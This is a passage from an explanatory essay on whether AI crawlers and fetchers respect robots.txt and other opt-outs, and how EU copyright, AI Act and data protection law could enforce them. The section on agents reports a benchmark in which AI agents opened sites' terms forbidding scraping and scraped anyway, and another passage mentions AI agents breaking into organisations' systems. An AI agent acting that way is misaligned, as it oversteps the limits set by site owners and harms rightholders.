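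In practice, crawling for training and fetching pages for users overlap. In tests for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu and colleagues observed Meta using the same two bot names for both, so a website could not refuse one use and allow the other. Pages fetched for users can also become training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, these may contain text from a site that blocked GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User.

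Training crawlers still account for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, though their share is shrinking, according to figures from the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security reported by Fortune (2026). Fetches triggered by users' questions grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, according to data cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Fastly, a competing network company, which counted about a fifth of its AI bot traffic as such fetches in mid-2025. All three companies sell protection against unwanted bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about bots, and their figures cover only the traffic they can see.

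### Seven of nine crawlers obeyed

Liu and colleagues built two small websites for their main test. On one, they told all bots to stay out, and on the other, they gave the same instruction to each AI bot by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled and recorded the visits from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI bots visited unprompted by the researchers, and seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, Amazonbot and Applebot. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and downloaded pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once and did not read the file. The visit puzzled the researchers because they had not asked ChatGPT to make one.

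This is good evidence about the seven crawlers, because the researchers checked network addresses as well as names and used the strictest rule. A crawler normally runs the same software on every site, so it probably treats a newspaper's robots.txt the same way. But the researchers had listed 21 AI bots, and the 12 that never visited may behave differently. A bot that doesn't identify itself would not appear in the results.

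The test also could not cover Google-Extended. Because no crawler visits under that name, a website's logs cannot show whether Google respects the refusal.

Artists expected AI companies to respect opt-outs less than the crawler test found. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals and more than half of them in North America. About 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of this group said they would probably use it, but 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about the file and had a personal website, 27 had not used it against AI crawlers, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

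Crawlers' compliance does little for artists like these, because a crawler can only obey an instruction that somebody has written. The survey probably overstates demand, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and respondents could express interest without having to act on it. Among artists on the member lists of two American artists' associations, only 49 of the 293 whose websites used Squarespace had switched on its simple AI opt-out.

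### Bots that act for a user

The evidence on ChatGPT-User has changed over two years, and so has OpenAI's policy. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on their closed websites. Both read robots.txt and did not open the pages. Third-party apps in ChatGPT's store used 23 different crawlers, of which only one obeyed robots.txt. Another requested the file incorrectly because of a bug, one usually skipped it, and 20 never requested it.

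Four months later, Cui, Zha and colleagues got a different result for ChatGPT-User in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. They used robots.txt to close one folder of a test website, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in it. According to the server's log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and the forbidden page within the same second. At the time, OpenAI told site owners in its documentation that they could exclude this bot through robots.txt. It is hard to say which result was typical, because the two tests used different rules, one for a whole site and one for a folder, and OpenAI may have changed its software in between.

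Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT about current prices and rankings on five websites that excluded ChatGPT-User. It answered between 36% and 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site. They treat this as proof of access, but it is much weaker evidence than the server log because a film's ranking or a product's price often appears on other websites too.

Chen and colleagues ran the most recent test, between September and November 2026. They published pages containing secret codes and asked AI models about the pages through the companies' APIs. A correct code in the answer proved that a bot had fetched the page. ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt, while Claude-User had requested it in the hour before 99.9% of its page visits.

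The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. For OpenAI this inference is sound, because a bot cannot follow a file it never reads, and OpenAI's documentation supports it. The inference is weaker for xAI, because its fetcher did not use its own name, so the researchers could not have recognised a request for robots.txt as coming from xAI. The study shows that Claude-User reads robots.txt, but it did not test whether Claude-User obeys a ban, because the test pages were open to all bots.

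OpenAI states in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a human initiates its visits. This reasoning has some merit, since nobody expects a person to check robots.txt before opening a page in a browser. But a browser shows that person the page with its advertisements, whereas a chatbot's software processes the page and may give the user only a summary. Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store fetched pages and use them to answer other customers' questions. A visit that one person initiated can therefore supply answers to many people, which is closer to what a search crawler does.

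### What the developers promise

The table compares companies' published statements with what researchers observed. The statements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers and on xAI come from documentation that Chen and colleagues cited in 2026. The other statements come from the two 2025 studies, and the companies may have changed them since.

| Company | Training | Search | Fetching for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
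| OpenAI | GPTBot: promises to obey, and did | OAI-SearchBot: promises to obey, and did | ChatGPT-User: rules "may not apply"; did not read robots.txt in 2026 |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot: promises to obey, and did | Claude-SearchBot: promises to obey; untested | Claude-User: promises to obey; reads robots.txt, but untested against a ban |
| Google | Google-Extended: promises to obey; outsiders cannot check | Googlebot: promises to obey | Treats bots that users control as exempt |
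| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent: no promise found; obeyed | No separate bot tested | Meta-ExternalFetcher: claims an exemption; Meta's assistant obeyed in 2024 under other names |
| Perplexity | No separate bot tested | PerplexityBot: promises to obey | Perplexity-User: claims an exemption |
| xAI | Documentation silent | Documentation silent | Documentation silent; compliance unclear |
| ByteDance | Bytespider: no promise found; disobeyed | No separate bot tested | No separate bot tested |
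| Common Crawl | CCBot: promises to obey, and did | None | None |

The companies agree far more about training than about fetching pages for users. Anthropic is the only one whose current documentation applies robots.txt to all its bots without an exemption for users' requests. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of chatbot answers therefore cannot rely on one rule for every company. The October 2026 pledges will do little to change this, because the shared token covers only training.

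Crawler documentation can also be incomplete. When Cui and colleagues used the Deep Research feature of Google's Gemini, a bot visited their server under the name "Google", which matched none of the names in Google's list of crawlers. A site owner who had copied every name on that list into robots.txt would have had no rule for this bot.

In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was fetching pages from websites that had disallowed its declared crawler, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Perplexity had already exempted its user fetcher from robots.txt in its documentation, so such a dispute is partly about whether a visit counts as crawling or as help for a user. Cloudflare has an interest in the answer because it sells the tools that block these visits. But its customers had stated what they wanted, and they didn't consent to the exemption just because Perplexity documented it.

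### Why a single compliance rate misleads

TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' websites, regularly publishes a compliance rate. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the share it had found earlier. That share could have risen without any bot changing its behaviour, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI companies were becoming less respectful of opt-outs.

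The rapid growth of fetching during 2025 probably explains some of the increase in the violation rate that TollBit reported. Suppose training crawlers send 90 requests and never open a forbidden page, while fetchers send 10 and open a forbidden page with half of them. The overall violation rate is 5%. If the fetchers now send 60 requests and behave as before, the rate rises to 20%. New bans can also raise the rate without any change in crawler behavior, because a visit that was permitted in January counts as a violation in June if the site has since forbidden it in robots.txt.

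The number of websites where a bot ignores an opt-out depends partly on how many sites disallow it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, in which ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on more sites than any other bot. But more sites also disallow ChatGPT-User than any other bot of its kind, so it had the most opportunities to break a rule. A fetcher that fewer sites disallow could ignore every ban and still rank better.

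Compliance also depends on how strict the rule is. Researchers at Duke University changed robots.txt in controlled steps over 40 days, observed 130 bots that identified themselves, and found that fewer bots complied with stricter rules. Bots that collect data for search engine optimisation (improving a site's position in search results) complied most often. Search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers fell in between. An opt-out from training usually bars a bot from the entire site, so an average that includes milder rules may overstate how well bots respect opt-outs.

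The Duke researchers attributed some of the violations to impostors, which are bots that use the name of a respectable crawler. A website's log may then record a visit by "GPTBot" that OpenAI had nothing to do with, so named companies appear to commit more violations than they do. Undeclared bots make the overall violation rate look lower than it is, because they look like human visitors and researchers leave them out. Digiday reports that TollBit counted one AI visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one in 50 two quarters earlier, but the true proportion of AI visits is probably higher because many scrapers are indistinguishable from people.

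A rightholder needs a narrower figure than any of these. The photographer with the harbour picture needs to know whether training crawlers obey a complete ban, and the seven crawlers in Liu and colleagues' test did. The newspaper that wants to stop chatbots from replacing its articles needs the figure for fetchers, which is much less encouraging.

### Agents that read the rules and scrape anyway

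People can now ask a general-purpose AI agent to collect data from a website, without using any company's crawler. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested how such agents behave on websites whose terms of service prohibit scraping. An agent based on a GPT model opened robots.txt in every trial and the terms in 82.8% of trials, but it complied in only 14.2%.

The agents gave reasons in 535 of 1,260 trials. In 69.7% of their reasons for scraping a site that explicitly prohibited it, they relied on a permissive robots.txt and disregarded the site's terms. When the instructions contained a strong legal warning, most agents stopped opening the terms and robots.txt, even when the researchers had supplied the links.

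Courts disagree about opt-outs written in prose. The Hamburg Regional Court reasoned that AI can understand a website's terms, which is increasingly true. But *ScrapeBench* attributes most of the violations to agents misinterpreting terms they had opened. A developer could presumably do better with software built to detect opt-outs. Until developers use such software, a publisher that states its refusal only in its terms and leaves robots.txt open gives agents the justification they used most often.

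### Pages from somebody else's archive

When GPTBot obeys an opt-out, OpenAI's own crawler doesn't take the page, but developers may still get it from other sources. Many also use Common Crawl, and some buy data from companies such as Webz.io, which runs its own crawlers. Cui and colleagues collected robots.txt files from 582,281 popular websites. GPTBot appeared in 13,495 of them and Webz.io's Omgilibot in 1,319. They also found 1,583 websites that blocked GPTBot completely but gave full access to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, including elsevier.com, the site of a large scientific publisher.

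When the developer copies the newspaper's article from an archive, it makes a new reproduction and needs its own licence or exception, regardless of who crawled the page. If the newspaper had validly opted out by then, the TDM exception in Article 4 should not cover the new copy. The same applies if a research organisation assembled the archive lawfully under Article 3, because a company that trains a commercial model cannot rely on the organisation's exception.

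The developer can argue that the newspaper's robots.txt blocked only GPTBot and allowed CCBot. After the Amsterdam ruling, that argument is strong for a company the file does not mention, but weaker for OpenAI, whose training crawler the newspaper expressly refused. It would be odd if OpenAI could avoid that refusal by getting the same article from Common Crawl. A general reservation, such as a TDMRep value of 1, avoids this problem because it is not limited to named crawlers.

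The companies promise less than this reading of the law requires. A promise that GPTBot obeys robots.txt does not cover purchased data. The final Code of Practice and the October pledges do not cover it either.

Opt-outs written in prose are particularly ineffective at keeping pages out of training datasets. Cui and colleagues examined websites whose published policies prohibit AI training and found 197,151 pages from 75 of them in FineWeb, a dataset made from Common Crawl. Many of these sites allowed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt, so collecting the pages did not necessarily violate their robots.txt rules. Whether a developer may train on the pages in Europe depends on whether a prose policy is a valid reservation of rights, and courts disagree about that.

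AI developers can lawfully train on opted-out work if they buy a licence from someone who owns the necessary rights. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites removed restrictions on GPTBot, and Liu and colleagues traced many of these changes to licensing agreements between publishers and OpenAI. Such a deal does not cover a freelance photographer's pictures if she licensed them to the publisher only for display.

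### Opt-outs that come after the download

Many website owners opted out only after companies had copied their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from FineWeb. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from websites that blocked Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025. Even if CCBot obeyed robots.txt on every visit, developers would still be training on text whose publishers have since opted out.

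The original download remains lawful if it met the conditions of Article 4 at the time, but it is less clear whether the developer may keep the copy after a later opt-out. The directive lets the developer keep it for as long as TDM requires and contains no express rule that a later opt-out ends this permission. A developer can argue that purging old datasets whenever a website changes a text file would be unworkable. The newspaper can reply that the permission to keep copies is part of the exception, which applies only while nobody has reserved the use.

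The newspaper's position is stronger when the developer starts a new training run. The software loads the article into memory again, perhaps after copying it to other machines. These are new reproductions made after the opt-out, so the developer would need a new justification for them. If courts accept this argument, a late opt-out would protect the article from later training runs but not from those already completed. The decided cases concerned the original copying or scraping, so they do not settle the point.

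Developers could check for opt-outs added after data was collected. FineWeb-Edu records the web address and collection date of each text, so software can look up the site's current robots.txt before training begins. Developers can do the same for images. For *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), researchers requested robots.txt from the websites behind an image dataset and received a usable file from 81,273 of 96,436 addresses. Looking up the files again costs little compared with training a large model, but it would not reveal opt-outs in metadata or terms of use.

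Companies' crawler policies do not commit them to such checks. A company can keep a promise to obey robots.txt without deleting anything it collected earlier, because the promise covers only its bot's future visits. Spawning, by contrast, intended developers to read ai.txt whenever they downloaded media for training, so that a changed preference would also apply to links collected years before. Google-Extended could work similarly, since it governs the use of pages that Google has already downloaded. But as Liu and colleagues stress, the company alone decides how to interpret such a control, and outsiders cannot see whether it applies a new refusal to old copies.

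Fetchers create a smaller version of the same problem, because chatbots can keep using saved copies of pages. Chen and colleagues changed test pages after a chatbot had fetched them, then asked the chatbot about them again. OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new version after about half an hour, while Anthropic's and xAI's chatbots gave outdated answers for a day or more. On popular public homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers relied on a copy more than a week old. The study didn't test changes to robots.txt, but a newspaper that blocks fetchers today should probably expect some answers to draw on its old articles for a while.

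### Models already trained

Deleting an article from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The slides for a talk on *Somesite I Used To Crawl* list "No Take-Backs" among the general limits of controls on AI crawlers. Article 4 does not expressly entitle a rightholder to have a model retrained if she opts out after it was trained.

The AI Act does not change this for older models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models do not require providers to retrain models released before 2 August 2025, or make them "unlearn" material, if this cannot be done for past actions or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases. The timing of an opt-out does not matter for memorised copies under the Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA v OpenAI*.

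Cui and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised text from websites that exclude the model developers' training bots. They gave each model a sentence from an article and asked for the next one. Of 1,796 sentences, Gemini 1.0 Pro produced 112 in nearly the original wording, Claude 3 Haiku 95 and GPT-4o-mini 65. The researchers describe these matches as possible violations of robots.txt.

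A crawler may have collected these articles before the websites objected, instead of ignoring their opt-outs. All 1,796 sentences are from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI announced GPTBot that August, so no website could have named GPTBot in robots.txt when the articles appeared. The test could also have overstated memorisation, because the prompts for these three models included words from the target sentence. A model could sometimes have produced a close match by arranging those words sensibly.

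## Can a breach be found, proved and punished in the EU?

Suppose the photographer's robots.txt has long disallowed AI crawlers, and she suspects that a company trained an image generator on her harbour picture anyway. Under the Hamburg appeal court's approach to the burden of proof, the company would have to show that the TDM exception covered its copy. But she must first show that the company made a copy. Kneschke could show this easily because LAION had published the web addresses of the pictures in its dataset. Companies that sell models rarely publish such a list.

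Like Company's case shows that training is much harder to prove than grounding. Szpunar saw nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on the company's articles, but he presumed that Gemini had used them to answer questions. The distinction is sensible because anyone can ask a chatbot about an article and compare the answer with the original, whereas training takes place on the developer's own machines.

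### What server logs show

A web server normally records each request, with the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gives. The photographer has good evidence that OpenAI downloaded the harbour picture if her log shows GPTBot requesting robots.txt and then the picture, from a network address that OpenAI lists as its own. The address matters because impostors also use the name GPTBot. She also needs a dated copy of her robots.txt, since the log records that a bot fetched the file but not what it contained that day.

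The log doesn't record what happened to the picture afterwards. The company may have discarded it while filtering the data, or never used it. But copyright law restricts the copying itself, so downloading a picture for TDM despite a valid opt-out can infringe even if no training follows. She would still have to convince the court that the download was for TDM, and the company's own description of GPTBot as a training crawler would help her.

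A log with no visits from an AI company's crawler is weak evidence that the company did not copy the picture. The company may have taken it from Common Crawl, a data supplier or the travel magazine's website, and an undeclared bot looks like a human visitor in the log. A log also cannot show whether Google used a page for Gemini. Many creators never see a log because their hosting company keeps it and may delete it after a few weeks.

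### What the public summary should contain

The AI Act gives rightholders another source of evidence. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of GPAI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, partly so that rightholders can enforce their rights. The European Commission published a template for this summary in July 2025. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

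In its reply to Parliament, the European Commission lists what providers should disclose:

- descriptions of their public and private datasets, with the large public ones listed by name
- the names of their crawlers, the period of collection and the type of content crawled
- the top 10% of all the domains they scraped

A final part of the form deals with opt-outs from TDM and the removal of illegal content.

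A large provider that crawled 20 million domains should therefore list 2 million. A national newspaper would probably be among them, but a photographer's portfolio with a few hundred pictures almost certainly would not. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so one that crawled as many domains could stop at 1,000. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a studio that fine-tunes somebody else's model discloses only its fine-tuning data and names the original model.

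An entry on the list would show that the provider took something from the newspaper's site during a certain period, but not which articles it took or whether the opt-out was in place when the crawler visited. If the newspaper had blocked the crawler throughout that period, the entry would be strong evidence of a breach. Dataset names can also help smaller sites. Common Crawl publishes an index of each release of its archive, so if the summary named the releases, the photographer could check whether they contain her pages.

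For unlisted sites, the Commission recommends that providers answer rightholders' questions about particular domains. This is voluntary, although it would probably help the photographer more than anything else in the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* also criticises the template for accepting broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets, when precise figures would be more useful. The Commission has to weigh demands for more detail against trade secrets, because a complete list of sources would show competitors how a company built its dataset. Trade secrecy justifies some limits, but it hardly explains why a company couldn't tell a website's owner whether it crawled their site.

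### What providers have published

Providers were slow to publish summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The number of summaries rose to 39 by early August, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and to 80 by early December. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines led more providers to publish than the duty alone had, though companies also released many new models during those months.

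The later counts come from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl but did not identify the version they used, so rightholders could not check its index. Providers also rarely explained how they keep up with rightholders' requests. The table shows the lab's findings on five large providers, with grades from its December tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, in the last column.

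| Provider | What the lab found in August 2026 | Usefulness grade in December |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One summary for a broad family of models, despite significant differences between them | C |
| Mistral | Separate summaries within a model family, but no crawler names | C |
| Microsoft | Vague wording, such as that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content | C to F, depending on the model |
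| OpenAI | Summary on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from the model's documentation | D+ |
| Anthropic | Separate summaries within a model family, but vague dates of collection for some data | D+ |

A missing crawler name also causes problems outside court, because a newspaper that blocks crawlers by name cannot block one whose name it does not know.

By December the lab had graded 64 summaries, and 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI received the best grades. These developers mostly advertise open or licensed training data, so they have less reason to keep their sources secret. Their summaries show that the template is workable, although a company that crawled much of the web would find it harder to complete.

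The grades do not measure how well a summary deals with opt-outs. Only 46 of the lab's 242 criteria concern scraped data, and another 17 cover data processing, which includes opt-outs. A provider can therefore earn a decent grade with a clear, accessible document that does not let the photographer find out whether the provider crawled her site. The lab also lists 46 models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. It calls this list preliminary, and some of the models may share a summary with another model.

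### What a model's output can prove

Coincidence cannot plausibly explain why a model reproduces a long, distinctive text. GEMA used this kind of evidence to win its case over song lyrics. Whoever tests the model has to make sure the text comes from its parameters, because a chatbot with web access may have just fetched the page.

Even when a model reproduces a text word for word, the output does not show where the developer got it. The lyrics of a famous song are on thousands of websites, and the developer can argue that it took them from one that had not opted out. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that argument fails for memorised lyrics because the TDM exception does not cover them, with or without an opt-out. Output is therefore the best evidence in memorisation cases, where an opt-out matters least.

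The photographer is in a weaker position. An image generator may produce a harbour much like hers because it was trained on thousands of pictures of other harbours. A distorted copy of an agency's watermark would suggest that the developer trained on the agency's previews, but not identify which ones. Her picture may also have been used even if the model produces nothing like it, since models do not memorise most of their training data.

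To catch a chatbot that fetches pages, website owners can repeat Chen and colleagues' test with secret codes on a page closed to the chatbot company's bots. The test rarely detects training, because a model is unlikely to memorise a code that appears only once in its training data.

This evidence doesn't have to prove the whole case. Under the EU's 2004 directive on the enforcement of intellectual property rights, a claimant who has presented the reasonably available evidence for a claim can ask the court to order the other side to produce specific evidence it controls, as long as confidential information is protected. A vague suspicion would not persuade a judge to order a search of the developer's records, but a log entry and a summary that mentions the right dataset might.

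### Should the law presume that a work was used?

Some lawmakers want to shift this burden to the developer. Under a rebuttable presumption of use, a court would assume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would apply the presumption whenever any indication from a model's development, deployment or output makes the use plausible. Lawmakers could also limit the presumption to providers that fail to publish an adequate public summary.

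The main argument for a presumption is that the developer, not the photographer, has the evidence. A developer that records the address and date of every download can check a claim with a quick search. And if hardly anyone can prove that a developer ignored an opt-out, the developer has little reason to respect it.

In the policy brief funded by Meta, Biga lists a presumption of use as a major barrier to data access, alongside a duty to license every item. He estimates that the opt-out model would preserve €942 billion of potential EU output by 2035. But that estimate compares opt-outs with a licensing regime, which is a much bigger change than a presumption. A presumption would leave the TDM exception in place, so developers could still copy any work whose owner had not opted out.

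Practical objections are harder to answer. The harbour picture may be in a dataset under another website's address, cropped and without her name, so the developer would have to search by content to prove that it is absent. A studio that fine-tunes a model cannot know what the original developer collected. German law also requires companies to delete their copies when they no longer need them for TDM, so a company that obeyed could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting companies keep a list of the works' addresses and digital fingerprints after deleting the copies.

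A presumption of copying would not make the photographer's opt-out valid or establish when the copy was made. The company could admit using the picture but claim to have downloaded it before she changed her robots.txt. To help her, the law would also have to make the company prove the download date.

EU law contained no such presumption in early December 2026. In its reply to Parliament, the Commission promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would give rightholders the information they need, and to investigate ways to strengthen their position in enforcement. A presumption would fit either promise, but the Commission did not commit to one.

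### What a court can order

A claimant with enough evidence can ask a national court for an injunction, damages or both. The 2004 directive sets the common framework, and national law fills in the details.

Owners of copyright or a related right can sue. Licensees, collecting societies and professional bodies that defend rightholders can too, where national law allows it. GEMA could therefore sue on behalf of songwriters. The travel magazine, which only has permission to print the harbour picture, may well be unable to sue. A shop platform that writes an opt-out into its customers' robots.txt files cannot enforce it, because the platform has no copyright in the customers' pictures.

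An injunction forbids the company to continue infringing, whether or not it was at fault. For the photographer, a court could order the company to stop downloading her pictures and to remove them from the dataset. Judges can also order the destruction of infringing goods and, in appropriate cases, of tools used mainly to make them. But the order has to be proportionate, so a court is very unlikely to have a model deleted because one of the several billion pictures used to train it was included unlawfully. The claimant would have a better argument for deletion if the model had memorised the work.

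Damages normally depend on whether the infringer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. A machine-readable opt-out can also help prove this. If the log shows that the crawler read a ban in a robots.txt file and then took the picture, the company will struggle to claim that it didn't know. That claim would be more credible if the ban was in the terms of use, on a page the crawler never opened.

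The court can base damages on the actual harm, including lost profits and the infringer's unfair profits, or award a lump sum of at least the licence fee the infringer should have paid. If a training licence for one picture costs €2, the photographer might win €2 after a lawsuit that costs thousands. The loser usually has to pay the winner's reasonable legal costs, so a failed claim could ruin her. An agency with 100,000 pictures could claim €200,000 on the same basis. Suing is therefore realistic mainly for agencies, publishers and collecting societies, or for individuals like Kneschke who are willing to fight over a principle.

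Courts have ruled or commented on the form of an opt-out in four disputes, with poor results for rightholders. Kneschke and the Dutch publishers lost, BoligPortal lost its interim order on appeal, and the Budapest case concerned a search engine. None of the four has ended with a developer paying damages for training a generative model on opted-out work. OpenAI lost in Munich over memorised lyrics, for which no opt-out was necessary.

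### The AI Office's powers

Public enforcement avoids some of these problems, because the AI Office does not have to prove that a provider copied a particular picture. It can ask whether the provider has a copyright policy and follows it. The Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

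The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, while a start-up with €10 million could in theory be fined more than its turnover. The photographer would not receive any of the money.

The later deadline for older models, 2 August 2027, applies to their summaries as well as to the copyright policy. Pinsent Masons notes a limited exception for older models where the provider cannot supply the information despite its best efforts. This weakens rightholders' position because records of older crawls are the most likely to be incomplete.

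The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began, without moving these dates. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amending regulation, the digital omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It gave the Commission inspection powers and other new tools to supervise certain AI systems, such as those built into very large platforms. A draft act from October would give the Commission five years to fine the operators of these systems, extendable to ten. These provisions concern AI systems, whereas the copyright duty applies to models. The AI Office began enforcing the model rules on schedule, and after the amendment the AI Accountability Lab still treated 2027 as the start for older models.

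### Who can complain to the AI Office?

The photographer has no obvious place to report a provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three new channels. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. Companies that build on somebody else's GPAI model can report that model's provider through a separate channel. Anyone who works with a provider can report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

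Neither of the first two fits a rightholder whose complaint is about a model's training data. She can still write to the Office, but she may wait a long time for an answer. The whistleblower tool could help her more, though indirectly, because an engineer who knows that a company's crawler ignores robots.txt has evidence that no outsider can obtain.

If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the photographer can also complain to the company through its contact point. Signatories promise to handle such complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but the Code sets no deadline and names no independent body to review a refusal. Complaining costs little, creates a written record and notifies the company of her opt-out, which would make later copying harder to excuse.

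### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. One of those chapters covers copyright, but this does not show that the Office has examined how any provider detects opt-outs. Mätzler's firm represents GPAI providers before the Office, so he has seen the process closely, but from the providers' side.

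The best-known requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, not copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links them to incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says that the Office is investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish summaries. That investigation could help rightholders considerably if it makes providers name their crawlers and domains.

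No fine over a copyright policy was publicly known by early December, four months after the powers took effect. Investigations of this kind usually take much longer, so the Office may still act. But Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* argues that the AI Act's duties have had little practical effect on developers' behaviour and that opt-outs offer "hypothetical protection at best". The growing number of summaries suggests that the Act has changed what companies publish, but there is much less evidence that it has affected their data collection.

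### Data protection law as another route

Web pages often contain personal data, such as names, portraits and contact details, so a developer that scrapes them also has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whichever copyright exception it relies on. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published draft guidance on this in July 2026.

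The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* say private developers "should" exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures such as robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHAs. The EDPB bases this on data minimisation, the principle that companies may process only the personal data they need. The executive summary is more cautious and lists the exclusion among measures that "could" ensure compliance.

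The signal also matters when a developer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for scraping, as private companies usually do. The developer then has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. In one of the EDPB's examples, a person uploads data to a platform that blocks scraping with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data. The EDPB concludes that this person cannot reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data for AI. In another example, a developer respects TDM opt-outs and takes several other precautions, and the EDPB considers that the balance will generally favour the developer.

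Under Article 4 of the copyright directive, a developer may copy a site's text for TDM if the site has not opted out. But the EDPB stresses in its guidelines that a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent under the GDPR, and the developer still needs a legal basis for any personal data on the page.

The guidelines also cover scraped datasets that a developer obtains from someone else, which the final Code of Practice largely leaves out. The developer is normally responsible for its own use of the data, even if another company scraped it. As good practice, the EDPB recommends publishing a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages, with the date or period of collection. This would be much more detailed than the AI Act's list of top domains, and the photographer could use it to find out in minutes whether a company had scraped her site.

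This route is of limited use to her, however. Data protection law protects people, so a newspaper company cannot rely on it for its articles, and a picture of an empty harbour may contain no personal data except the photographer's name in the credit. If she has published a self-portrait, she can complain to her national authority without hiring a lawyer. The authority can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the basic principles. But it would assess how the developer handled personal data, and it could not award her a licence fee.

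The guidelines are also still a draft. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB repeated the recommendation in a four-page summary in October, during a public consultation that ran until the end of that month. The final text could be weaker or clearer. Ideally, it would clarify whether a site "clearly" opposes scraping if it blocks GPTBot but admits every other crawler.

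### The competition inquiry into Google

Competition law deals with publishers who can technically opt out but cannot afford to. In June 2026, Google introduced an opt-out from its AI search features and said using it would not affect ordinary rankings. Google announced the opt-out on the day the United Kingdom ordered it to provide one, according to Stanciuc, and made it available worldwide.

In July the European Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the option and what would persuade them to. It also asked about Google's decision in May to merge its AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. That question matters because a newspaper that opts out may keep its place among the ordinary links and still lose readers if most people look only at the AI answer above them.

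If the Commission found that Google had abused a dominant position, it could order changes to the opt-out or fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It would not have to decide whether robots.txt is machine-readable or whether grounding counts as TDM. But such cases often take years, and because the inquiry concerns the search market, it offers little to a photographer complaining about an image generator made by a company without a search engine.

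### What the 2026 copyright consultation could change

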